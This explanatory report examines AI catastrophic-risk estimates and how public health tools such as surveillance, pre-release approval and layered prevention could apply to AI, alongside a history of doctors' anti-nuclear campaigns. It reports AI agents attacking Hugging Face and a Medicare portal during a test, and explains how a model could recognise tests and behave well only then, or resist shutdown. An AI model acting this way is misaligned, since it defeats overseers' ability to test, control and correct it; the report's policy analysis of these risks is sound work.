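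The Commission's 23.1 billion is mostly a forecast, because most of the deaths are in the future. CNN cites estimates that 60% of adults could be overweight or obese by 2050, though cheap weight-loss drugs might keep the share lower. But a hundredfold error is hard to imagine, since hundreds of millions of people are already obese and doctors know how obesity affects them. The estimates from the two groups of AI forecasters differ by more than a hundredfold.

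Rare disasters are harder to estimate than obesity, though some have left a record. *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050* cites an estimate that a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 has a 2% to 3% chance of occurring in any year. Researchers reached it with extreme value theory, a statistical method that uses the frequency and size of past extreme events to estimate how often others will occur. If the chance were the same every year, the probability of at least one such pandemic in 75 years would be:

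- At 2% a year: 1 − 0.98⁷⁵ = 78%
- At 3% a year: 1 − 0.97⁷⁵ = 90%

Nuclear war has a shorter record. The Commission found 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. These can't be used to calculate the probability of a war, because nobody knows how close each one came to causing one, but they do show that a war really could start by accident. The attack on Hugging Face might be a similar warning for AI, but it is much less informative, because the agents were trying to pass a test and much more would have had to happen before anybody died.

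For asteroids, astronomers can calculate a probability even though no human being has experienced a large impact. They have worked out the paths of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and *Extinction of the human species* gives the chance that one will hit the Earth in the next century as about 1 in 120,000. Most would not kill everyone, but if one did, the expected loss in the example would be:

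400 billion ÷ 120,000 = 3.3 million DALYs

The asteroid's 3.3 million DALYs are about 300 times below the Commission's threshold of one billion. Murray says the Commission excluded meteors, and this calculation suggests that the exclusion made little difference. The example assumes that an asteroid and a misaligned AI would kill the same number of people, so the gap between 3.3 million DALYs for the asteroid and 10.4 billion for AI comes entirely from their probabilities. Astronomers based the asteroid probability on observations, while the AI probability comes from opinion.

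*Extinction of the human species* explains that this is difficult to avoid because there is no history to use for entirely new developments, so researchers must rely mainly on the subjective judgement of experts. Ord says his estimates are meant to show the right order of magnitude rather than a precise probability. If his one in ten could be anything from 3% to 30%, the expected loss from AI in the example would be between 12 billion and 120 billion DALYs, or half to five times the figure for obesity.

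A table that lists 23.1 billion for obesity beside 10.4 billion for AI hides this difference, because both numbers look equally precise. Publishing a range for AI that includes the estimates of both sceptical and worried forecasters would be more honest, even if the range were very wide.

### Are these numbers unscientific?

Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls percentage predictions of doom "absolutely unscientific". Heidy Khlaaf says scientific claims must be falsifiable, which leads to a similar criticism. If someone forecasts a 2.6% chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100 and humanity survives, the forecaster can reply that survival was always the likely outcome. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to check the forecast. Eric Xing argues in Scripps News that before governments legislate, somebody should establish a chain of physical evidence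 with measurable consequences.

The objection is right that the percentages are opinions rather than measurements, and averaging thousands of them does not change that. If all the respondents rely on the same few books and arguments, a larger survey will more precisely measure what AI researchers believe without showing whether they are correct.

People can't test a probability for an event that happens only once, including a surgeon's estimate that a particular patient has a 5% chance of dying in an operation. They trust the surgeon's estimate because she has operated on hundreds of similar patients, and about one in 20 of them died. Forecasts of the risk from misaligned AI have no such group of similar cases behind them.

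Forecasters can partly make up for this by predicting smaller events that can be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that an AI event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event does happen, experts and superforecasters think there is a one-in-four chance that it will happen by 2031. It should therefore be possible to see within a few years which forecasters are doing well on events of this kind.

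A good record on accidents would be only modest evidence about extinction. The panel expected most such events to come from cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, and these might have little to do with whether a superintelligence would seek control. A small disaster could also make a large one less likely. Some panel members thought governments would respond to early disasters with protective rules before AI could kill 10% of the population.

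#### Why governments need some estimate

A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide how much to spend on reducing it. If it spends nothing, it acts as though the danger were too small, or too hard to reduce, to be worth any money. Ibrahim Abubakar, an epidemiologist on the Commission, says its figures are meant to show leaders what threats they may face and how much difference their decisions could make.

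Suppose several governments consider a joint programme to test AI systems before release. For the same money, they could save 100 million DALYs with vaccines and clinics. In the example where extinction costs 400 billion DALYs, the programme would save:

- 0.1% × 400 billion = 400 million DALYs, if it lowered the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points
- 0.01% × 400 billion = 40 million DALYs, if it lowered the probability by 0.01 points

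The programme would be a better use of the money than the clinics in the first case and a worse one in the second. The governments would break even at a reduction of 0.025 points. This calculation is the same whether the total risk is 2% or 20%, so the surveys don't provide the number the governments most need, which is how much the programme lowers the risk. That is probably harder to estimate than the risk itself.

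This weakens the reply to Abbass and Khlaaf but doesn't defeat it. The governments can't use the calculation to decide whether to fund the programme, but they can use it to work out how effective the programme would have to be. They could then ask engineers whether a reduction of 0.025 points is plausible, which is a more useful question than whether AI will kill everyone. Some measures might also pass the test even if their effect on extinction risk weren't counted, for example if they prevented enough cyberattacks on hospitals.

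Someone who rejects the percentages can still support regulation. Abbass thinks the situation is still controllable, but he also says governments should not stand idle while AI develops. A government could follow his advice by funding measures that look worthwhile across a wide range of probabilities and changing course as evidence arrives. Some important evidence should arrive by 2030, when it should be clear whether AI is closer to the panel's slow world or its rapid one. The panel's forecasts for the rest of the century differ fivefold between the two. If the Commission gets the yearly review it wants, its estimate for AI ought to change far more than its estimate for obesity.

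## Which public health methods can be applied to AI risk?

Four public health methods have clear counterparts for AI: exposure studies, surveillance, approval before release, and prevention at several levels. Exposure studies suit the harms that chatbots and algorithms already cause, because those harms happen many times, but such studies can do little about a loss of control, which has never happened. The other three could help with both, although governments have so far put only weak versions of them into law.

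### Exposure studies

Exposure studies compare people who encounter more of something with similar people who encounter less. Epidemiologists who study air pollution distinguish ambient exposure, the concentration of a pollutant in shared air, from personal exposure, the amount one person breathes in. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh and colleagues apply the same distinction to AI. A teenager who confides in a chatbot has personal exposure. Her grandfather, who has never used one, still has ambient exposure if an algorithm decides how long he waits in an emergency department. Education about chatbots might protect the teenager, but it wouldn't help her grandfather, who depends on the hospital or a regulator to get the algorithm right.

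Hours of use are a poor measure of personal exposure. One person may spend an hour a day with ChatGPT to practise French, and another because he has nobody else to talk to. Parikh and colleagues would also record which systems people have access to, which they choose, what they use them for and how much they depend on them. To describe the wider environment, they would record the laws in force, each platform's safety filters and how often each company updates its model.

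Surveys already collect some data on who uses AI. In a survey of 1,163 American adults, 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. About 30% of Black adults used AI for health, compared with 16% of White and 9% of Hispanic adults, though some of these groups were small. If AI health advice helps or harms people, Black Americans may therefore feel the effect first. Researchers cannot check this because, according to Parikh and colleagues, no nationally representative survey links AI use to health outcomes.

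They also think laboratory experiments are too short to answer the question, and compare them to studying diet by measuring a single meal. They propose three other designs, including cohort studies and target trial emulation. A cohort study follows people over time, as in their plan for a study of teenage depression. In target trial emulation, researchers describe the randomised trial they would like to run, including who could join and when treatment would begin, and then find existing records that match it as closely as possible.

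The third design, the quasi-experiment, uses a change that a company or government makes for some people and not others. Suppose a company adds a stricter safety filter to its chatbot in one country a year before it does so in a neighbouring one. During that year, hospital visits for self-harm fall from 50 to 44 per 10,000 users in the first country and from 60 to 58 in the second. The fall in the second country indicates what would have happened without the filter, so the estimated effect is:

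(44 − 50) − (58 − 60) = −4 visits per 10,000 users

This comparison is valid only if self-harm would otherwise have followed the same trend in both countries. OpenAI created a rough version of such an experiment in August 2025, when it restored GPT-4o for paying customers only, but outsiders would need the company's records to study it. Parikh and colleagues want laws that require AI companies to share data with researchers. They also want registries of AI exposure, modelled on systems that track drug side effects.

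Parikh and colleagues discuss several limits of the comparison with pollution. AI can improve health as well as damage it, and a moderate amount might help where a large amount harms. A study that looked only for a steady rise in harm could miss both effects. Standard methods also assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else and that everybody gets the same treatment. Both assumptions are roughly true of a blood pressure tablet, but what one person clicks on can change what an algorithm shows her friends, and a chatbot adapts its answers to each user.

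Exposure studies could also help detect a gradual loss of control. Every year, researchers could ask hospitals, power companies and food distributors how long they could operate if their AI systems stopped. If the answers fell steadily from months to hours, health officials could act before anyone was hurt.

### Surveillance and incident reports

Public health surveillance means continuously collecting reports of illness so that officials notice an outbreak while it is small. The International Health Regulations are the WHO's binding rules for doing this across borders. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) sets out the latest amendments. A government that learns of an unusual health event must assess it with a standard set of questions. If the event might become an international emergency, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of that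 assessment. The WHO's director-general consults the country and decides whether to declare an emergency.

A government must report a health event that meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread to other countries, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. For a few diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza, a government must report even a single case, whether or not the patient recovers. The threshold is low because one mild case may be the start of a pandemic.

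AI laws mostly require reports only of serious incidents. In the EU AI Act, *Article 73* sets this rule for "high-risk" systems, such as some used in medicine. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission hopes these reports will help it detect risks early, but most of them will describe harm that has already occurred. Reporting may also start later than planned. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the main requirements for many high-risk systems to December 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

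The other EU rules cover the most capable general-purpose models, which the law classifies as posing "systemic risk". The EU AI Act defines systemic risk partly by "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health", so under European law such a model could already count as a threat to public health. The definition doesn't specify how likely or how large the effects must be. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category instead of resolving the uncertainty.

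Developers of these models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets more exact deadlines. Companies that sign the code must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and databases, and let outsiders report problems to them (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires AI developers to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes what they must report. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, complained in September that no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill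 Switch”* (2026).

| Rules | Who reports to whom | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | governments to the WHO | events that may become an international health emergency | 24 hours after assessment |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | providers to national authorities | serious incidents | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
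| EU code of practice, most capable models | developers to the AI Office | serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| California's SB 53 | developers to the state | mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |

The attack on Hugging Face exposed the weakness of California's reporting threshold. The state's view was that the attack did not have to be reported, according to a caption in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls can count without an injury, but the state did not apply that category here. Requiring harm first is like waiting for a new influenza virus to kill someone before reporting it. The EU code might have covered the attack,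 because it gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, as the law firm BCLP notes. But the code is voluntary, and OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible.

In November 2026, a panel of experts advising Newsom proposed requiring AI companies to report more types of incidents and shortening the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. California's legislature would have to pass a law before these changes could take effect.

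OpenAI took almost two months to document the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal and 83 days to report it. A shorter reporting deadline, counted from when the company documented the break-in, would have made only a modest difference. A 15-day limit would have brought the warning forward by about a week and a 48-hour limit by about three weeks. The health regulations address the delay before documentation by requiring countries to build the capacity to detect events as well as report them. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants the law to do something similar by requiring monitoring for serious incidents while developers train and test their models.

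The incident also crossed a border, and AI has no equivalent of the WHO to pass on a warning. If a government refuses the WHO's help with an outbreak and the risk is large enough, the WHO should tell other countries what it knows. Reports under SB 53 go to California officials, who have no similar role in warning Australia.

Surveillance can provide evidence for better laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a main purpose of California's SB 53, which lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. This evidence will be much more useful for preventing a catastrophe if it includes near misses, because a catastrophic loss of control might be the first incident to meet the law's current reporting threshold.

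### Approval before release

In most countries, a company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it. The company tests the drug in stages, giving it to more people only after the earlier results look acceptable. It starts with a few dozen volunteers to look for dangerous reactions and find a safe dose. It then tries the drug on perhaps a few hundred patients, and finally compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in up to several thousand.

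Even a large trial can miss a rare side effect. If each patient has a probability *p* of suffering it, the chance that none of *n* patients does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians find the highest *p* that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no cases, which is approximately:

*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

A trial of 3,000 patients with no cases of liver failure can't rule out a rate of one in 1,000, so regulators keep collecting reports after a drug goes on sale.

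AI developers test their models before release too, but the law gives regulators much less power over whether a model is released. Companies that sign the EU code must send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before they put it on the market, according to ALLAI (2025). California requires large developers to publish a summary of their safety assessments. In 2026, Illinois passed the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). These rules resemble a duty to disclose trial results, whereas a drug company must wait for permission to sell its drug.

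California's panel would go further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) says the state would set the standards, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. The testers' independence would need protection. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The panel suggested the state could assign auditors rather than let companies choose them.

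In one respect, AI is easier to test than a drug. Nobody can give a medicine to a million volunteers, but a developer can run a million test conversations. Suppose none of them produces a dangerous answer. The true rate could still be as high as three in a million, and if 800 million people each had one such conversation a week, that would mean:

800,000,000 × 3 ÷ 1,000,000 = 2,400 dangerous answers a week

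With only 3,000 test conversations, the same calculation would give 800,000. Both figures depend on the tests resembling what real users write. Drug trials can meet this condition more easily because they recruit people who have the disease, whereas a tester who invents a conversation with a suicidal teenager may not write what a real teenager would.

A medicine also has a stated purpose, which determines what a trial should measure, whereas people may use a chatbot for anything from homework to help with psychosis. OpenAI tested its sycophantic GPT-4o update on users before release, and they seemed to like it, but whether users like an answer doesn't show how it affects their health. To measure the harm, the company could have given the update to a random group of users and looked for worsening mental health over several months. Such a trial would suit chatbots well, though it would delay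 each release.

Approval before release may come too late to prevent loss of control. An experimental drug can't harm the public while it is locked in a cabinet, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Laboratory safety rules are a better comparison than drug approval, because they require scientists to have suitable containment before they begin an experiment with a dangerous virus. For AI, similar rules would mean checking the test environment, and perhaps the training plan, before a developer starts. The proposal to cover every stage from training onwards is a step towards this.

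### Levels of prevention

Public health divides prevention into three levels. With cervical cancer, for instance, vaccination against the virus that causes most cases is primary prevention, because it stops the disease from starting. Screening is secondary prevention, because it finds abnormal cells early enough to remove them. Treatment that prolongs a patient's life or reduces her disability is tertiary prevention.

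A model that knows how to make a dangerous virus could be managed in a similar way:

- **Preventing the hazard:** the developer leaves detailed virology out of the training data, or keeps a model that has this knowledge away from the public.
- **Catching it early:** software looks for dangerous conversations, and companies that make DNA check what their customers order.
- **Limiting the damage:** health services detect an outbreak, isolate patients and distribute vaccines, while the developer shuts the model down.

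The first level offers the most protection, because no one can extract knowledge the model lacks. But the omitted virology may also help a scientist develop a vaccine, and a model that can search the web might find what its developer left out. Keeping the model from the public still leaves the knowledge available to the developer's staff and to the model itself.

Early detection runs into a familiar problem with screening. When a disease is very rare, most people who test positive don't have it. Suppose one conversation in a million is dangerous, and a filter catches 99% of those but also flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. Among a billion conversations, it would flag:

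- 990 of the 1,000 dangerous conversations
- about 1,000,000 harmless ones.

Only about one flagged conversation in 1,000 would be dangerous, so if the company banned everyone the filter flagged, it would ban large numbers of biology students. Doctors deal with this problem by giving people who test positive a second, more accurate test. If a second check kept 95% of the dangerous conversations and cleared 99.9% of the harmless ones, about 940 dangerous and 1,000 harmless conversations would remain, which people could read. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes, so running similar software twice would help much less.

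At the third level, the virus is already spreading. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the panel's plan to let officials halt a model immediately if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of control. After each halt, the state would investigate and update its safety guidance. A halt would stop the model from helping anyone else, but it would not stop the outbreak. It would also achieve little if the developer had published the model's weights, because people could keep running their own copies.

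In the example so far, a person is trying to get the virus. If a misaligned model were trying to get it, a filter on users' requests would be useless, because no user would have made a dangerous request. The developer would have to monitor what the model did instead, including the orders it placed and the messages it sent to laboratories. DNA companies could use the same checks in both cases, since the checks examine the sequence regardless of who ordered it. Vaccines and isolation would also work equally well whoever made the virus, and they would help against natural pandemics too. Governments can therefore justify these three measures without first deciding whether misuse or misalignment is the greater danger.

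### Where the comparison with disease fails

Public health depends heavily on learning from earlier cases, but there can be no earlier cases of human extinction. Health agencies do prepare for diseases that don't exist yet, but they can usually study similar ones. A new coronavirus, for example, is likely to share many features with earlier coronaviruses. The closest things to superintelligence that researchers can study are present AI systems, and experts disagree about how much the two would have in common.

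Models also change faster than researchers can study them, which complicates both approval and cohort studies. The approval process for flu vaccines offers a partial solution. Manufacturers change the vaccine as the virus evolves, and regulators approve the new version without a complete set of trials because the rest of the product stays the same. An AI regulator could likewise require fewer tests after a small update. But OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o was only an update to an existing model, so the size of a change may not reliably predict its effect on users.

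The most serious difference is that a capable AI may behave differently when it recognises a test. Bacteria can evolve resistance to a drug, but they don't grow more slowly because a microbiologist is looking at them. Suppose a model would break the rules in 1% of real tasks, recognises 99.9% of tests, and always behaves well when it does. Among 10,000 tests, it would fail to recognise about ten, and the expected number of violations would be:

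10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.1

The testers would most likely see none. Using the formula from drug trials, they would conclude that the rate was at most three in 10,000, when the true rate was 33 times that limit. More tests of the same kind would increase their confidence but add little information. This problem weakens approval before release more than it weakens the other methods, because approval relies on tests that the model could recognise.

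Public health has already dealt with companies that behave differently during tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Food inspectors visit restaurants without warning for a similar reason. AI developers can monitor models during real work and build tests from records of real tasks, which should be harder for models to recognise as tests. However, a food inspector who finds rats can close the kitchen, whereas a model that first misbehaves outside a test might already be able to avoid being stopped.

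Loss of control therefore calls mainly for primary prevention, supported by surveillance of near misses. Screening and emergency shutdown help only while people can still intervene. The panel's recommendation that developers demonstrate that they can shut down their models is useful because it would test the procedure before an emergency. But a successful drill with a model that accepts shutdown would be weak evidence that people could shut down a model that resists.

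## What can doctors and health organisations add?

Doctors can record the harm AI does to their patients and work out what an AI disaster would do to a population. They have little to add on whether an AI would escape human control, and it is uncertain how much people would listen to them about this. The advocates' main reason for expecting people to listen is an earlier campaign in which doctors warned the world about nuclear war.

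### The campaign against nuclear war

In the early 1960s, doctors from Harvard and other Boston institutions began meeting at the home of the cardiologist Bernard Lown. Lown had been studying sudden cardiac death until he heard a speech on nuclear war and decided that the threat of nuclear war mattered more. According to Miller (2018), in *Chain Reactions*, many people then thought a war between the United States and the Soviet Union was likely, but they knew very little about the effects it would have. Lown's group, which took the name Physicians for Social Responsibility, set out to research those effects.

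The New England Journal of Medicine published the results on 31 May 1962. In one paper, the doctors imagined a 20-megaton bomb on Boston and an 8-megaton bomb on an air base about 20 miles away. This was a simplified version of the Soviet attack that a congressional subcommittee expected on the city. They estimated the effects from data on the atomic bombings of Japan and the firestorms that ordinary bombs had caused in Hamburg. They calculated that the Boston bomb would destroy everything within four miles, including most of the area's hospitals and medical staff. Of the 3.3 to 3.7 million people in greater Boston, about two million would die immediately and another million would be injured.

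In another paper, Lown, Victor Sidel and Jack Geiger asked what the surviving doctors could do for the injured. Suppose 1,000 doctors survived, shared the million patients equally, and gave each one ten minutes. Each doctor would need:

1,000 patients × 10 minutes = 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours

A doctor who worked 18 hours a day would take more than nine days to see every patient once, and many would have died by then. Lown and his colleagues concluded that because doctors could not treat the victims of a nuclear war, they had to help prevent one.

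The movement became international in 1980, when American and Soviet doctors founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), the organisation on which Armitage models his proposed coalition. Harvard Magazine's *Free Speech, the Bomb—and Donald Trump* traces the idea to James Muller, a young cardiologist who thought of it in the 1970s. By 1985, IPPNW had 145,000 members in 40 countries. It also reached millions of people through a discussion of the medical consequences of nuclear war broadcast on Soviet television in June 1982, according to IPPNW's *Studies, reports, other print resources (chronological)*. When IPPNW won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985, the Nobel Committee praised it for "spreading authoritative information" about what atomic warfare would do.

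### How much did the campaign achieve?

The prize shows that the Nobel Committee admired the doctors, but it is poor evidence that they made war less likely. *Global Environmental Change*, an article that urges clinicians to act on climate change, credits IPPNW's member groups with "a major role" in changing policy debate and public attitudes. Historians are more cautious. *Transnational Professional Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War in Britain* (Laucht, 2017) does not try to measure the campaign's impact and calls doing so "a problematic task".

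In *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that scientists and doctors influenced the Soviet side. The publisher acknowledges in its summary that many observers consider the influence of such groups negligible and give the Reagan administration sole credit for ending the Cold War. A review of the book in Physics Today calls Evangelista's argument powerful.

A pause in Soviet nuclear tests shows why the dispute is hard to settle. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped the tests on 6 August 1985, intending to resume them after the end of the year, but extended the pause through 1986. IPPNW says that Lown and his Soviet co-president, Yevgeny Chazov, met Gorbachev and helped persuade him to extend it. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* instead begins its account of the pause with the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, by then one of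 Gorbachev's close advisers. Both accounts may be true. But if several people were urging Gorbachev to extend the pause and he was already inclined to, nobody can tell whether he would have done it without the doctors.

The British campaign had a narrower aim, so its results are easier to see. Margaret Thatcher's government maintained that civil defence and effective medical care would be possible in a nuclear war. The Medical Campaign Against Nuclear Weapons, IPPNW's British affiliate, disputed this, and its membership grew from about 1,100 in October 1981 to about 3,500 four years later. A British Medical Association (BMA) report also concluded that the health services could not cope with a nuclear attack, and BMA delegates approved it in 1983 after a long debate. The doctors had won the medical argument within their own profession, but the government still disregarded the campaign's views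 on civil defence.

They also had trouble deciding how political to be. The campaigner Helen Caldicott recalled journalists asking why doctors were talking about a political issue at all (quoted in Drollette, 2018). Soviet members usually needed their government's approval to attend IPPNW's meetings, and the Daily Express called IPPNW "a bogus organisation" that did more for Soviet propaganda than for peace. But refusing to take political positions also caused problems for the Atomic Scientists' Association, a British group of the 1940s and 1950s. Nature described one of its statements as "lamentably weak", and Laucht thinks the refusal contributed to the group's collapse. A doctors' coalition on AI would face the same choice as soon as somebody asked whether it supported a moratorium.

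Health organisations later took a more direct part in making international law. IPPNW launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons in 2007, and ten years later governments adopted a treaty banning the weapons. *Reducing the risks of nuclear war*, a 2023 editorial, says the World Medical Association, the International Council of Nurses and other health bodies had key roles in the negotiations, where they presented evidence about the effects of nuclear war. By then 92 countries had signed the treaty and 68 had become full members, but none of them had nuclear weapons. A global AI treaty, such as the one Faerron Guzmán proposes, would have the same weakness if the countries with the most advanced AI developers stayed out.

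### What doctors knew about the bomb

Doctors spoke with authority about nuclear weapons because some of them had treated the victims. IPPNW's *Physicians and Nuclear War* describes how doctors struggled to care for people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. About a decade later, doctors also found raised levels of strontium-90 and iodine-131 from nuclear test fallout in children and adults, which was evidence that the weapons were already affecting people in peacetime.

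Nobody has comparable evidence for an AI catastrophe. In the Boston study, each step of the calculation rested on something that had already happened: a bomb of a certain size destroys a certain area, a known number of people live there, and burns and collapsing buildings kill a certain share of them. For a misaligned superintelligence, researchers don't know how powerful it would be or whether it will ever exist. The number of deaths would also depend on which method the AI chose.

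An even more important difference is what the public needed to learn. In 1962, people already believed nuclear war was possible, and the doctors told them how bad it would be. With AI, people disagree mainly about whether a system could escape control and whether it would try. They already know that extinction would be bad, so describing the harm, which was the doctors' most successful contribution to the nuclear debate, would not address either question.

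Medical knowledge is much more useful for disasters short of extinction. Suppose a cyberattack cuts off power and water in a city where 2,000 people have kidney failure. At three sessions each, they normally need 6,000 dialysis sessions a week, but emergency generators and stored water allow only 1,500. Even if doctors cut everyone to one session a week, they would be 500 sessions short. Kidney specialists, unlike AI researchers, can estimate how long patients would survive on this schedule and which could wait. Similar calculations for insulin, ventilators and intensive care would show a government which supplies to store. The work would also be useful if a solar storm caused the blackout, so a health ministry could justify it without believing that AI is dangerous.

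The closest counterpart to strontium-90 is the harm that chatbots may already be doing. Psychiatrists and GPs could routinely ask patients whether they use a chatbot, and record what it said and how long they used it. Good records would help establish whether chatbots make people ill, but they would not show that a more capable system will seek power, just as strontium-90 in a child's body did not show that a nuclear war was coming.

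### Would a health message persuade people?

Armitage expects a description of AI's health effects to "resonate with policymakers and the public", but he infers this from history rather than experiments. *Global Environmental Change* makes a similar inference about climate change, which it describes as nuclear war "in slow motion".

Experienced campaigners believe the approach works. Ira Helfand, a doctor and longstanding leader of IPPNW, told Miller that people think they understand nuclear war, much as young smokers think they understand cigarettes, but that their pupils dilate when he describes an attack in detail. But surprise during a talk is weak evidence that the listener will later vote differently or write to a politician. Most people who go to hear a doctor speak about nuclear war are probably already worried about it.

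The history also can't separate the message from the messenger. IPPNW's audiences heard about burns and radiation from doctors, at a time when many people were already frightened of war. They might have been just as impressed by a doctor who talked about military strategy, or by a physicist who talked about burns. An experiment could tell these apart. Suppose researchers randomly divide 4,000 people into four equal groups and show each group a short film in favour of independent safety tests for AI. The speaker is either a doctor or an engineer, and the film either describes effects on health or describes the risks in general terms. Afterwards, the following invented shares support the tests:

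| Speaker | General message | Health message |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 50% | 52% |
| Doctor | 55% | 57% |

The health message adds two percentage points and the doctor adds five. With 2,000 people on each side of each comparison, the margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 2,000 + 0.25 ÷ 2,000) = 3.1 percentage points

The researchers could therefore be fairly confident that the doctor made a difference, but not that the health message did. On these results, campaigners should find doctors to speak for them, but have little reason to rewrite their arguments in medical terms.

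The film would also have to be specific about the danger. A viewer who hears a doctor warn about AI may think of a faulty diagnosis and conclude that hospitals should buy better software. Researchers could check this by asking viewers which policies they support as well as how worried they are. Until there is such evidence, it is a reasonable guess that calling AI a health threat would help persuade people.

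### What public health specialists worry about

A British survey suggests that Armitage would have to persuade his colleagues before he could build his coalition. In *An opportunity to seize or a threat to mitigate?*, Roy-Highley, Oskrochi and colleagues surveyed members of the UK Faculty of Public Health, which sets standards for specialists in the field. They analysed 188 responses collected between December 2024 and March 2025. Most questions were about members' knowledge of AI, their use of it and the training they wanted, and none was specifically about catastrophic risk. Respondents could also describe their hopes and concerns in their own words.

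Of the 152 people who described the dangers of AI in public health, 66 (43%) mentioned inaccurate or useless output and 63 (41%) mentioned bias. Another 21 (14%) worried that AI would help harmful people, companies or governments, and eight mentioned job losses. There were only two mentions of AI systems becoming "rogue" and threatening humanity's existence.

The survey shows that misaligned AI was not among the dangers that these specialists most readily associated with their profession. It does not show that only about 1% of them take the existential risk seriously. The question was about dangers "in public health", which prompts people to think about their own work, and someone who writes two sentences about bias may have other fears as well. The survey also took place more than a year before AI agents attacked Hugging Face.

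Many respondents also lacked the knowledge to contribute much to the debate. Only 44% said they could discuss the risks and limitations of AI in their own professional area, and 36% had no knowledge of machine learning, the methods developers use to train modern AI. The most common source of information was the news, which 63% relied on. One respondent wrote, "I have a sense of some danger but haven't the knowledge to grasp it". Almost all respondents (93%) wanted guidance from the Faculty.

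The true gap in knowledge may be wider. Roy-Highley and colleagues recruited people through the Faculty's newsletter, informal networks on social media and the mailing list of an AI and digital public health group, so people interested in AI were probably more likely to answer. The sample was not random, so its percentages can't be applied to all British specialists.

The report's finding that 54% of practitioners use generative AI in their work is especially uncertain, because only 39 people answered that question. Even if those 39 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 38% to 70%. In a separate survey of 141 staff at the UK Health Security Agency, the figure was 42%.

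Roy-Highley and colleagues are more hopeful about the skills specialists already have. They point out that epidemiologists' "positive predictive value", the share of people with a positive test who actually have the disease, is the same quantity that AI engineers call "precision". With fairly little training, specialists could therefore help judge a company's claims about a filter for dangerous conversations. They would need much more training to judge whether a model is hiding its intentions.

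### What health organisations ask for

The Faculty report mentions developers' warnings that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and cites McCoy and colleagues, but its recommendations don't address that threat. It calls on the Faculty to lobby for assessments of how AI tools in health and social care would affect inequality, for rules on transparency and privacy, and for governments to consider AI's environmental impact. The inequality assessments might have exposed the bias in the American care algorithm, but they would not have covered the OpenAI test from which agents attacked Hugging Face, because no health service was buying those agents.

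Some calls for action on AI are narrower than they sound. In *Mind the (widening) gap*, del Rey Puech, Payne and colleagues (2026) write that the public health community is "ethically obligated" to engage with AI. They recommend better training, teams from several disciplines, investment in data, and public participation. These steps could make AI fairer and more useful in public health, but someone could support them all without believing that AI might cause mass death. Similarly, a medical association that demands that AI be safe for patients may only mean that diagnostic software should be accurate.

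The Lancet Commission went much further by naming AI as a possible cause of extinction, but its 35 commissioners don't speak for the world's doctors. Nor do the two IPPNW office-holders who wrote about AI with McCoy, because signing an article doesn't commit an organisation's members to a policy. The World Medical Association and the nurses' council gave stronger support to the nuclear treaty. They took part in the negotiations as organisations and had decades of medical research to present. To do the same for AI, they would have to agree on questions about loss of control, such as whether outsiders should inspect a developer's containment before it trains a new model. They would also need computer scientists to supply most of the evidence.

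### Do people still trust doctors?

American data partly support Armitage's claim that health professionals have the public's trust. *Why Should Clinicians Care About Infectious Disease Existential Hazards?* (Ball, 2025) cites a 2024 Gallup poll in which 53% of Americans rated doctors' honesty and ethics as high or very high. That put doctors among the five most trusted professions, after nurses, pharmacists and military officers. Members of Congress, who would have to pass any federal law on AI, got 8%.

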